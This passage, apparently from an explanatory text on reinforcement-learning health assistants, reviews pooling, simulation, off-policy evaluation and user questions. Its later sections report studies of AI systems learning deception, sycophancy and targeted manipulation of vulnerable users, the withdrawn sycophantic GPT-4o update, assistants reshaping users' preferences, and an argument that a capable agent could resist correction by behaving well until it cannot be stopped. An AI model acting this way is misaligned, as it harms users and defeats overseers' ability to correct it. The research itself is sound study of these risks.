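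After the trial, the researchers built a simulator from the 72 participants' data and compared the common model with a separate model for each person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds per session with the common model and 69.4 with separate models. The simulation was large enough to rule out chance, but a difference of 0.3 seconds is unlikely to affect dental health. At the 25th percentile of participants, the two methods were indistinguishable, at 43.05 and 43.02 seconds. This is mildly reassuring about the people who brush least, but it is little evidence about people who respond to prompts in an unusual way, since they may be anywhere in the ranking.

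The reBandit algorithm goes between the two extremes:

a person's coefficients = common coefficients + that person's deviation

One method combines a common model with a deviation for each person, and estimates from the data how much people differ. The less they differ, the closer it keeps the deviations to zero and the more it relies on the common model rather than each person's own responses.

An unusual user can still wait a long time before the assistant adapts to her. Suppose a reminder adds 100 steps for the average person, and this effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 100. For one user, each reminder reduces her steps by 150, perhaps because it irritates her. Step counts also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 500 on each occasion, and the assistant sends reminders half the time. After n decisions, its estimate for her is on average:

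estimate = w × (−150) + (1 − w) × 100, where w = 100² / (100² + 4 × 500² / n)

After 20 decisions, w is one sixth and the assistant still estimates that a reminder adds 58 steps. The estimate falls below zero only after about 67 decisions, and at two decisions a day, a 30-day programme would end before then. If other users were more alike, with a standard deviation of 50, the estimate would take about 267 decisions to fall below zero, because the assistant would have more reason to attribute her results to chance. A common model with no personal deviations would hardly respond to her data. A button to turn reminders off would protect her much sooner than any of these estimates.

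Ghosh and colleagues tested reBandit in simulated trials with 120 users and 60 decisions per user. The simulated users engaged less the more messages they had received over the previous six decisions, and they recovered when the messages stopped. The researchers varied how strong this habituation was and how many users it affected. The table shows the average total engagement, out of a possible 180 points, when messages had little benefit.

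| Habituation | reBandit | One common model | Random choice, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Weak, all users | 126.0 | 125.8 | 125.2 |
| Strong, half of users | 123.2 | 123.2 | 119.0 |
| Strong, all users | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |

Both learners did much better than random choice when habituation was strong, presumably because they sent fewer messages. Personal deviations added less than one point without habituation and nothing when it was strong. They didn't help even when only half the users could habituate, though personalisation should help most there. Ghosh and colleagues point out that they gave habituation the same direction in everyone it affected, which made the simulated users more alike; real people may differ more.

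The MiWaves trial followed in spring 2024 and ran for 30 days with 122 people aged 18 to 25. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey in which 112 of them rated the number of messages from 1 (too few) to 3 (too many). The average was 1.95, but an average close to 2 could also result from similar numbers of people wanting more and fewer messages. The reported standard deviation of 0.13 doesn't show whether this happened, because whole-number answers with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.22.

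Of the 112 respondents, 73% said that no message had come at an inconvenient time. Some described messages arriving at work or in class, and one participant said that some messages caused guilt. There was no comparison group, so the survey can't show whether reBandit chose better moments than random choice would have, or whether it reduced anyone's cannabis use.

### Practising on simulated users

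Designers can make mistakes in a simulator without affecting real users. The simulator needs one model of how people behave when the assistant does nothing and another of how they respond when it acts. Designers often have data only for the first.

The Oralytics team was in this position. Their main simulator was based on toothbrush data from 13 people who had received no messages, so the researchers had to invent the effect of a message. They drew each simulated user's response from a range that excluded negative values, because they believed a message couldn't make the next brushing session worse. The simulation therefore could not include a user who skipped brushing because the messages annoyed them.

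They also had to make up a rule for habituation, under which a simulated user who received too many messages responded less to later ones. The response fell to 80% in one version of the simulator, to half in another, and to nothing in a third. After a week, it recovered fully if the messages had become less frequent, and otherwise shrank again.

In all three versions, the learner with no penalty for messaging did worst. But this shows only that a penalty helps if the designers have guessed the thresholds for habituation correctly, because the simulated users habituated at the same thresholds that the reward used. These were messages at more than half of decisions for good brushers and at more than 80% for everyone. A harder test would leave the reward unchanged but use simulated users who tire after three messages, or of only one kind of message.

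The reBandit simulator had a different weakness. It modelled 42 people from an earlier study that did send messages, but those messages encouraged people to complete surveys about their substance use, not to reduce it. The earlier study also had one decision a day instead of reBandit's two. Its messages had very little effect, so Ghosh and colleagues created further versions of the simulator in which messages had stronger effects.

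Such a simulator is still useful for rejecting bad designs. If a learner floods people with messages in a simulation built on the learner's own assumptions, it isn't ready for real users. Designers can also look for settings that work reasonably well under many assumptions. Trella and colleagues chose intermediate costs for this reason, giving weight to the 25th percentile of users as well as the average.

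A small pilot can then reveal problems that the simulator left out. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the Oralytics researchers ran an early version with 10 people before the main trial. That is far too few to measure habituation, but it may be enough to find that notifications don't arrive. Some failures still appeared only later. During MiWaves, the server twice ran low on memory and its algorithm and database crashed, which no model of a user would have predicted.

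### Learning from old records

If an assistant has recorded what it sent, how likely it was to send it and what happened next, it can estimate how a different policy would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the simplest method gives each recorded result a new weight:

estimated value = average of (probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy) × reward

Suppose an assistant has recorded 200 lunchtimes. It sent a plain reminder with probability 80% and a reminder that mentioned the weather with probability 20%. Users walked after 96 of the 160 plain reminders and 28 of the 40 weather reminders. To estimate the result of always sending the weather reminder, the assistant counts each of the 28 walks after a weather reminder five times (1 / 0.2) and ignores the walks after plain reminders. That gives 5 × 28 / 200 = 70%, compared with 60% for the plain reminder.

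The weights make the estimate uncertain. With 95% confidence, the true success rate of always sending the weather reminder is at least about 50%. If the users have agreed that success should not fall below 54%, the assistant can't yet switch to that policy. A policy that sends each reminder half the time has a lower estimated success rate, 65%, but with the same confidence its true rate is at least about 56%. The assistant can adopt this second policy and collect more results for the weather reminder before reconsidering. Users lose less at each step than they would in an unrestricted trial. Updating in a few large steps also gives people time to notice a change and object.

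If the designers write an entirely new reminder, the records contain no information about it, and the formula would divide by zero because the old policy never sent it. The designers can still use the records to work out how often the assistant could try it. Under the current policy, users walked on 62% of the recorded occasions, and the guaranteed rate is about 56.4%. Even if the new reminder failed every time, the assistant could send it on about 4% of occasions and stay above 54%. This works like the budget in conservative bandits, except that the margin comes from past records.

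Bounded randomisation allows such calculations by giving every existing intervention some probability. If the assistant had sent the weather reminder only 2% of the time, each result would count 50 times, and a single coincidental walk could change the conclusion. The recorded probabilities also have to be correct. Trella and colleagues classify an undocumented fault as a problem in its own right, because an analyst who didn't know about the blank schedules would treat the missing messages as decisions by the algorithm.

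Habituation is harder to correct for. Users saw the weather reminder on about one lunchtime in five, and it may have worked because it was unusual. If the assistant sends it every day, it could become as stale as the plain one, and the old records would not show this beforehand. The records also overrepresent people who kept the app, so a policy that looks safe in them may drive away new users.

### Starting with a guess

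Records from other studies can give a learning algorithm a better starting point. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes the data the Oralytics team had from 32 people over 28 days. The team used the data to help set the algorithm's initial estimates of ordinary brushing, but couldn't use it to estimate how much a message would help because the earlier study sent no messages.

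A language model could fill this gap with a guess about how someone in the walker's situation would respond. The guess might save many trials or add some, depending on how much weight the assistant gives it. Suppose reminders are worth sending if she accepts more than 25% of them, but she accepts only 10%. If the guess is also 10%, an assistant that follows it sends her none. If the guess is 50% and the assistant treats it as equivalent to two past observations, her responses bring the estimate below 25% after about four reminders. If the assistant treats it as equivalent to 20 observations, this takes about 34 reminders.

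The opposite error is more dangerous for learning. If the model were confident but wrong that she dislikes reminders, the assistant would stay silent and get no evidence to correct the guess. A probability floor limits the damage, though it means sending a few reminders. Designers can also check the model's guesses against the records of earlier users before relying on them, and give them little weight if they prove unreliable. This check is needed even when the model gives fluent reasons for its guesses. Trella and colleagues expect language models to need extra monitoring as well, because the same input can produce different outputs.

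### Asking instead of trying

The walker can say that she hates evening walks without taking one. In a 2019 essay for DeepMind, Leike and Reddy described a method based on this idea. A learned model of the environment generates hypothetical behaviour, a person rates it, and the agent learns its reward from the ratings before it acts. The method looks for informative cases, such as those on which its current estimates disagree, and the person can rate dangerous states without the agent entering them. Its tests used simulated users in a navigation task and a car-racing game, so they didn't measure how well people predict their own reactions.

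People often predict their own reactions badly, as the gap between imagined and real responses to phone notifications showed. Hypothetical questions work better for things the user already knows, such as whether she has a knee injury, than for how she will feel about the tenth reminder.

An assistant can decide whether to ask a question by estimating what the answer is worth. Suppose an accepted reminder gains 3 points and a rejected one loses 1. Half of all users accept 60% of reminders and the other half accept 10%, and the assistant doesn't know which group its user is in. A reminder is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 points for the first group and 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 points for the second. Without asking, the assistant should send reminders, because they are worth 0.4 points on average. If it knew the user's group, it would send reminders only to the first group and gain 0.7 points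 on average, so the answer is worth 0.3 points.

A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 0.3 points per occasion, or 6 points over 20 occasions. If the question costs as much as an unwanted reminder, it is easily worth asking. It wouldn't be for an assistant she planned to use only three times. Reliability matters too:

| Share of users who answer wrongly | Value of the answer over 20 occasions |
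|---|---|
| 0% | 6 points |
| 20% | 2 points |
| 30% | 0 |

At 30%, the answer is no longer accurate enough to change what the assistant should do. By the same calculation, the assistant should not ask any question whose answer wouldn't change its decision.

The assistant should also compare asking the question with running a trial. In this example, it would stop sending reminders if the user dismissed the first two. Asking would therefore interrupt a user who dislikes reminders once instead of about twice. This benefit is modest, but asking also protects the 16% of users in the first group who would dismiss both reminders by chance and then receive no more. The case for asking is much stronger when a trial could injure someone or make her leave.

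The effort a question takes depends on its form. MiWaves participants rated the effort of reading and acknowledging a message at 3.8 out of 10, typing a response at 4.7, and exploring a link at 5.2, so a question that needs a single tap should take less effort than one that needs a typed answer. Even easy questions become a burden when repeated. More people left HabitLab when it asked them about difficulty on every visit. Questions should count toward the same daily limit as reminders, or the assistant could double the number of interruptions while appearing to respect the user's limit.

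Asking about a behaviour can also change it. MiWaves asked participants twice a day about cannabis, sleep and stress. Of the 105 who answered open questions afterwards, 23 mentioned that these check-ins had made them more aware of their habits. One wrote that reporting their use "definitely prompted me to cut down use". This effect may be good for the person, but an assistant that doesn't treat its check-ins as interventions could credit a reminder with a change that the check-ins caused.

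### What each method asks of people

The five methods can work together, since randomised records make later estimates more reliable and a pooled model gives a new user a better starting point. They also shift the burden of exploration between people, so one user may face fewer trials because someone else has already been through them.

| Method | Who bears the cost | Data needed | What can still go wrong |
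|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded randomisation | The current user, who gets some useless prompts and misses some useful ones | Frequent decisions with recorded probabilities | Prompts come in bursts, or the floor keeps a harmful option in use |
| Pooling | Early users, and anyone who responds unusually | Comparable responses from many people | The assistant is slow to adapt to an unusual user |
| Simulation | Developers, and participants in the studies behind the simulator | Past behaviour and assumptions about how people respond | Simulated users behave as the designers expected and real ones do not |
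| Old records | Earlier users | Past interventions, their probabilities and their results | An intervention loses its effect when it becomes frequent, and new ones have no records |
| Questions | The user who has to answer | Answers that predict what the user will do | People misjudge their own reactions, or the question changes their behaviour |

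## Harmful patterns a learning assistant can settle into

Pooled data, old records and well-chosen questions all help an assistant find out sooner what earns it reward. If the reward leaves out something the user cares about, they also lead the assistant sooner to a policy that harms her. For example, the ten o'clock message helped the walker reach her goal but made her lose sleep. An assistant can find such a policy by trial and error, without anyone designing it.

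Suppose the assistant writes to the walker whenever she misses her goal, varying the wording. She gives a thumbs up to 50% of the planning messages, which propose a walk for tomorrow, and 70% of the comforting ones, which tell her she has earned a rest. At first, only 1% of the messages are comforting. If each round of training makes wordings more common in proportion to how often she approved them, the ratio of comforting to planning messages grows by a factor of 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 per round. Comforting messages make up just over half after 14 rounds and more than 99% after 28. Training multiplies what began as a random variation because the reward is the same whether a message helped her or only pleased her.

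### Approval in place of benefit

Companies have good reasons to train language models on their users' reactions. The feedback is free, tracks customer satisfaction, and lets the model adapt to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training can lead to.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, the best conversations received a thumbs up and the worst a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model on these labels. The model explored only through random variation in its replies. The four settings had about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

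| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking it | To leave out the drawbacks |
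| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The same happened in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding bad replies. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

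Training favours targeting because it earns the highest total rating. Suppose 100 users each rate the model +1 or −1. If the model gives everyone sound advice, 98 approve and two disapprove, for a total of 96. If it encourages everyone's harmful wishes, the total is −96. If it encourages only those two and gives the rest sound advice, the total is 100. Targeting raises the average rating only from 0.96 to 1, so a designer who watched only the average could easily miss it.

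Williams and colleagues found that standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, also missed the problem. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad replies often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users rewarded bad replies, the scores showed no difference. Reading a random sample of conversations would not be a reliable check either. At that 2% rate, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable users. If only one in five of their conversations contains a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none rises to 67%. Designers would do better to check the users who seem most dependent on the assistant.

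The researchers tried two remedies during training. One was to mix in examples from publicly available safety datasets. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a designer relying on them could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. This also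 earned approval, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

These experiments show that the process can happen, but not how often it does with real people. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They acknowledge that the setting in which users enjoyed a harmful first step was unrealistic. Their attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to show much about long relationships. Still, a personal assistant that learns separately for each user may not need to recognise vulnerable people as a group, because it can learn directly what wins that user's approval. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific models to make the problem worse.

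The main safeguard is to reward an outcome that the assistant can't change by pleasing the user. The booking model could deceive users because they couldn't see the tool's error, but a reward based on the airline's records would have given no reward for the lie, since the records would have shown that no ticket existed. The researchers did not test this, but it follows from the experiment's setup. For the walker, the equivalent reward would be based on steps from her tracker instead of thumbs up. The ten o'clock message showed that steps alone aren't enough, so the assistant also needs to measure what she might lose by walking more, such as sleep.

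### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company finished releasing an update to the GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

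The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, another post about the update, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

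This fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. OpenAI had changed several things at once, and neither post compares the update with an otherwise identical version without the new reward.

The posts give more detail about why the company's checks failed. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

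The trial was weak evidence because it measured thumbs up, preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not it helps anyone. The testers' doubts were less precise but more independent of the reward. A walking app trained on approval and judged by retention would have the same problem, because retention can also be high when an assistant does nothing useful.

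OpenAI responded by committing to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, give users more control over the model's behaviour, and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if trials with users looked good. The last commitment most directly addresses what went wrong, because the company had a warning but no rule that gave it priority over the metrics. These are plans, so they are not yet evidence that the new process works.

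### Changing the user to fit the reward

A user's later judgement can correct an earlier thumbs up if she has had time to notice the harm, but it is less useful if the assistant has changed what she wants in the meantime. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. They add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function.

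Suppose the walker's daily score is the share of her target that she reaches, up to 1. Her target is 8,000 steps, and with encouragement she walks 6,400, which scores 0.8. The assistant could instead spend the first day persuading her that 5,000 steps are enough. She walks only 4,000 that day, but from the second day on her target is 5,000 and she reaches it every time. The table shows the total score over ten days.

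| Target used to judge each day | Encourage her | Talk her target down |
|---|---|---|
| The initial one | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| The one she has on that day | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| The final one | 8.0 | 9.8 |

An assistant that maximises the score she would give each day persuades her to lower her target, and she then walks 1,400 fewer steps a day. After two days encouragement still scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5, but after three days persuasion leads, 2.5 to 2.4. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems in which an assistant can change someone's preferences once and permanently. If the average score after the change is higher than the best achievable without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

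Each way of judging has something in its favour:

- Initial preferences protect the walker from being talked down. But if a doctor later advises her to walk less, they keep the assistant pushing for 8,000.
- Current preferences respect the person who is living through each day. They also reward the assistant for making her easier to satisfy.
- Final preferences benefit from hindsight, and people often do understand their own interests better later. But an assistant that can shape those preferences is influencing its own judge.

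An assistant that serves a user's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him working as one. His preferences change as a result, and he is unhappy from then on.

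The numbers alone don't determine which preferences should count. If the walker had an injured knee and a physiotherapist persuaded her to aim for 5,000, the table would be the same, but most people would call that good advice. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant can often do nothing.

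One of the cautious objectives accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have:

expected reward of the policy under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under θ, for every reachable θ

Suppose the walker takes 6,000 steps a day if the assistant says nothing. With a target of 8,000, silence scores 7.5 over the ten days, so encouragement (8.0) passes and talking her into walking less (6.1) fails. With a target of 5,000, silence and encouragement both score the maximum of 10, so encouragement still passes. But if each prompt adds even a little burden, someone with a target of 5,000 would be better off without it, so encouragement fails too and only silence is left.

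Planning less far ahead is another partial remedy. An assistant that considers only one day has no reason to talk the walker into a lower target, because doing so loses it 0.3 points on the first day. But it also misses harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts users today and makes them trust the recommendations less tomorrow. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. An assistant that sends many prompts needs to look far enough ahead to notice habituation and burden, and this may be far enough for it to gain from changing the user's mind.

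A more practical safeguard is to let only the user change her target. Removing the assistant's access to the setting isn't enough, because it could still persuade her to change it herself. The designers should also prevent the assistant from experimenting with messages about the target, and make sure that it gains nothing when the target changes. For example, when they calculate the effect of earlier messages, they could use her previous average score, 0.8, for every day after a change. The assistant would then earn 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 points for persuasion, less than the 8.0 for encouragement. New messages would count towards the new target as usual. The example supports this rule, but only a trial could show whether it works when people also change their targets for other reasons.

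After a month, the app can also ask her to review the arrangement, in fixed wording that the assistant doesn't choose. It should show her what she wrote when she installed the app, such as "8,000 steps, without giving up my evenings", and ask whether she still wants that. If she has changed her mind, she can say why. She can then compare her earlier judgement with her present one, whereas a satisfaction rating records only the present one. The comparison can't show which judgement is right, and by then she may have adopted the assistant's reasons as her own. But a month is long enough for her to notice poor sleep or lost evenings, which a thumbs up given seconds after a message can't reflect.

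### Harm that moves elsewhere

An assistant can improve the behaviour it measures while making another worse. A person who spends less time on Facebook may spend more on YouTube, and an app that measures only Facebook would record this as a success. Kovacs, Gregory and colleagues (2019), in *Conservation of Procrastination*, tested whether this happens using HabitLab's browser extension and the Android version they had built.

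Each week, the researchers randomly chose whether HabitLab would intervene on every visit or on 20% of visits to each site or app that a user wanted to cut down on. They did not switch interventions off completely because users expected to see them. Over 132 days they collected data from 1,790 people in the browser, 782 on Android and 82 on both.

More frequent interventions reduced the time people spent on a targeted site from 313 to 288 seconds a day, or 8%. The effect on phones is less clear, because the paper's text reports a drop from 375 to 235 seconds, or 37%, but the coefficient in its results table corresponds to only about 4%.

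To check whether interventions shifted people's time to other sites, Kovacs and colleagues compared the share of visits to targeted sites that triggered an intervention with time spent elsewhere. In the browser, time on other sites also fell, from about 61 minutes a day with no interventions to 52 minutes when every visit to a targeted site triggered one. The researchers think this is because sites such as Facebook and Reddit are full of links, so people who spend less time there follow fewer of them.

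There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The other sites included any that people used for work, so spending nine fewer minutes on them may not be entirely a benefit. The reductions were also almost the same on targeted and untargeted sites, at 17% and 16%, possibly because people used the browser less in general on some days. The researchers randomised how often each site showed interventions, but the share of visits that triggered one also depended on which sites someone visited that day.

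On phones, the researchers found no significant effect on other apps and concluded that interventions there affect only the app they target. Many of the targeted phone apps were for messaging, where people often read a message, reply and turn off the screen, so there is no long browsing session to interrupt.

But the estimate for phones suggested displacement (p = 0.07). In the fitted models, intervening on every visit rather than never cut time on targeted apps by about three minutes a day and added about six minutes on other apps. The true change on other apps could be anything from a reduction of less than a minute to an increase of nearly 14 minutes. The data are therefore compatible with no displacement, but also with displacement several times larger than the reduction on targeted apps.

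The test across devices was even weaker, with only 82 people. It found no significant effect, but more frequent interventions on the phone could have changed time on targeted browser sites by anything from −32% to +60%. HabitLab also didn't measure tablets or television. The study gives some reassurance about browsers, but much less about phones or people who switch between devices.

Displacement can affect exercise too. Kovacs and colleagues mention a health intervention after which people were more active but also ate more. The safeguard is to measure both the targeted behaviour and the total the user cares about, such as all her time on distracting apps or all her steps in a day. While measuring, the assistant should vary its interventions at random, because otherwise it can't distinguish displacement from an ordinary busy week. Some displacement will still go unmeasured, since a tracker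 doesn't record that an evening walk replaced dinner with a friend. A review by the user can catch some of it.

### Can feedback repair the reward?

All these patterns arise because the reward omits something or because the assistant can influence the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest that agents could improve their rewards as they learn. They expect the most capable future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years, instead of from human examples and ratings.

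Silver and Sutton argue against ratings because an expert who judges a training plan in advance doesn't know whether it will work. They add that an agent trained on such judgements can't discover better plans that its raters don't recognise as better. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep or exam results. A user's report of how tired she felt after exercise also counts as grounded, because it describes what happened to her.

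A reward based on a single measurement would be hard to adapt to whatever a user wants, so one proposal sets the reward in two stages. The user states a broad goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns it into a reward calculated from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps, which the agent learns to maximise. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network over time. If a user's step count rises but she complains of exhaustion, the network can give more weight to sleep.

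This has advantages over training on approval alone. Most of the learning depends on results that the assistant can't change by flattering the user, and the user needs to give feedback only occasionally. The designers also don't have to get the reward right at the start, because the user can correct it. Silver and Sutton present the scheme as one possible approach, not a finished method.

Some alignment researchers agree that agents will learn this way but object that the scheme doesn't solve the central problem of giving a capable agent the same goals as its user. Adjusting the mixture of signals helps only if at least one mixture is safe to maximise. An agent trained to improve someone's heart rate, sleep and steps could do it by frightening or coercing them, however the signals are weighted. A penalty for distress would give the agent a reason to find a kind of pressure that the penalty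 doesn't cover. Rewarding the agent for the user's satisfaction can't solve this if the agent can influence that as well.

They also argue that correction comes too late for the most serious failures. Developers can usually watch today's agents for bad behaviour, change the reward and retrain them. An agent that plans well enough could foresee this and treat correction as an obstacle to its goal. It might then behave well until nobody could stop it, so success in correcting weaker agents doesn't show that the method will work on stronger ones. Giving the agent only short-term goals would reduce the danger, but it would also reduce the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive. The researchers think a safe reward probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

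The worry about late correction matters little for a walking app that chooses from a list of prompts, since the app can't hide its records or stop the user from deleting it. The objection that a learner can influence its own feedback already applies, as the experiments by Williams and colleagues showed. User feedback can therefore correct harms that the user notices and dislikes, such as exhaustion, but it worsens harms she approves of. The objection about planning would be stronger for an assistant that could also send emails, spend money or manage her calendar.

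### Limits and a stop rule

Better weights may not prevent a harmful trade, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in one term can always offset a loss in another. Suppose the reward weights steps at 0.7 and sleep at 0.3, and measures each as a share of its target. The ten o'clock message adds 2,000 of 8,000 steps, which raises the reward by 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The walker also loses one of eight hours of sleep, which lowers the reward by 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375. The assistant therefore sends the message, and would do so unless sleep had more than two thirds of the total weight.

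A ban on messages after nine in the evening works however the reward is weighted, because the assistant cannot send them. The limit should be something that software can check, such as a time, a number of prompts or a list of permitted suggestions. The filter in the booking experiment failed partly because it relied on a language model's judgement. Even a precise limit covers only the behaviour its designers anticipated. The assistant could learn to send its message at 8:55, so the designers still need to measure the user's sleep.

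Designers also need to decide in advance what would make them stop the learning. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI recognised the problem two days after the full release, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act quickly because it had an earlier version to return to.

For the walker, the rule could be that the assistant stops experimenting if her average sleep over two weeks is at least 30 minutes below normal, or if she says that something feels wrong, even if her step count is rising. It then goes back to her own lunchtime walk, with no prompts. If her sleep varies independently from night to night with a standard deviation of an hour, a two-week average has a standard error of 16 minutes. The rule would then detect a real loss of an hour a night in 97% of two-week periods and give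 a false alarm in 3%. She would be slightly more likely than not to have at least one false alarm in a year, which is acceptable because each one only pauses the experiments and prompts for a few days.

The reward should not include a penalty for triggering the rule that stops the assistant's experiments, because the assistant could avoid the penalty by prompting the walker mainly on nights when she leaves her tracker off and her lost sleep isn't recorded. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't decide when to resume. The app should show her what triggered the stop and wait until she switches the experiments back on.
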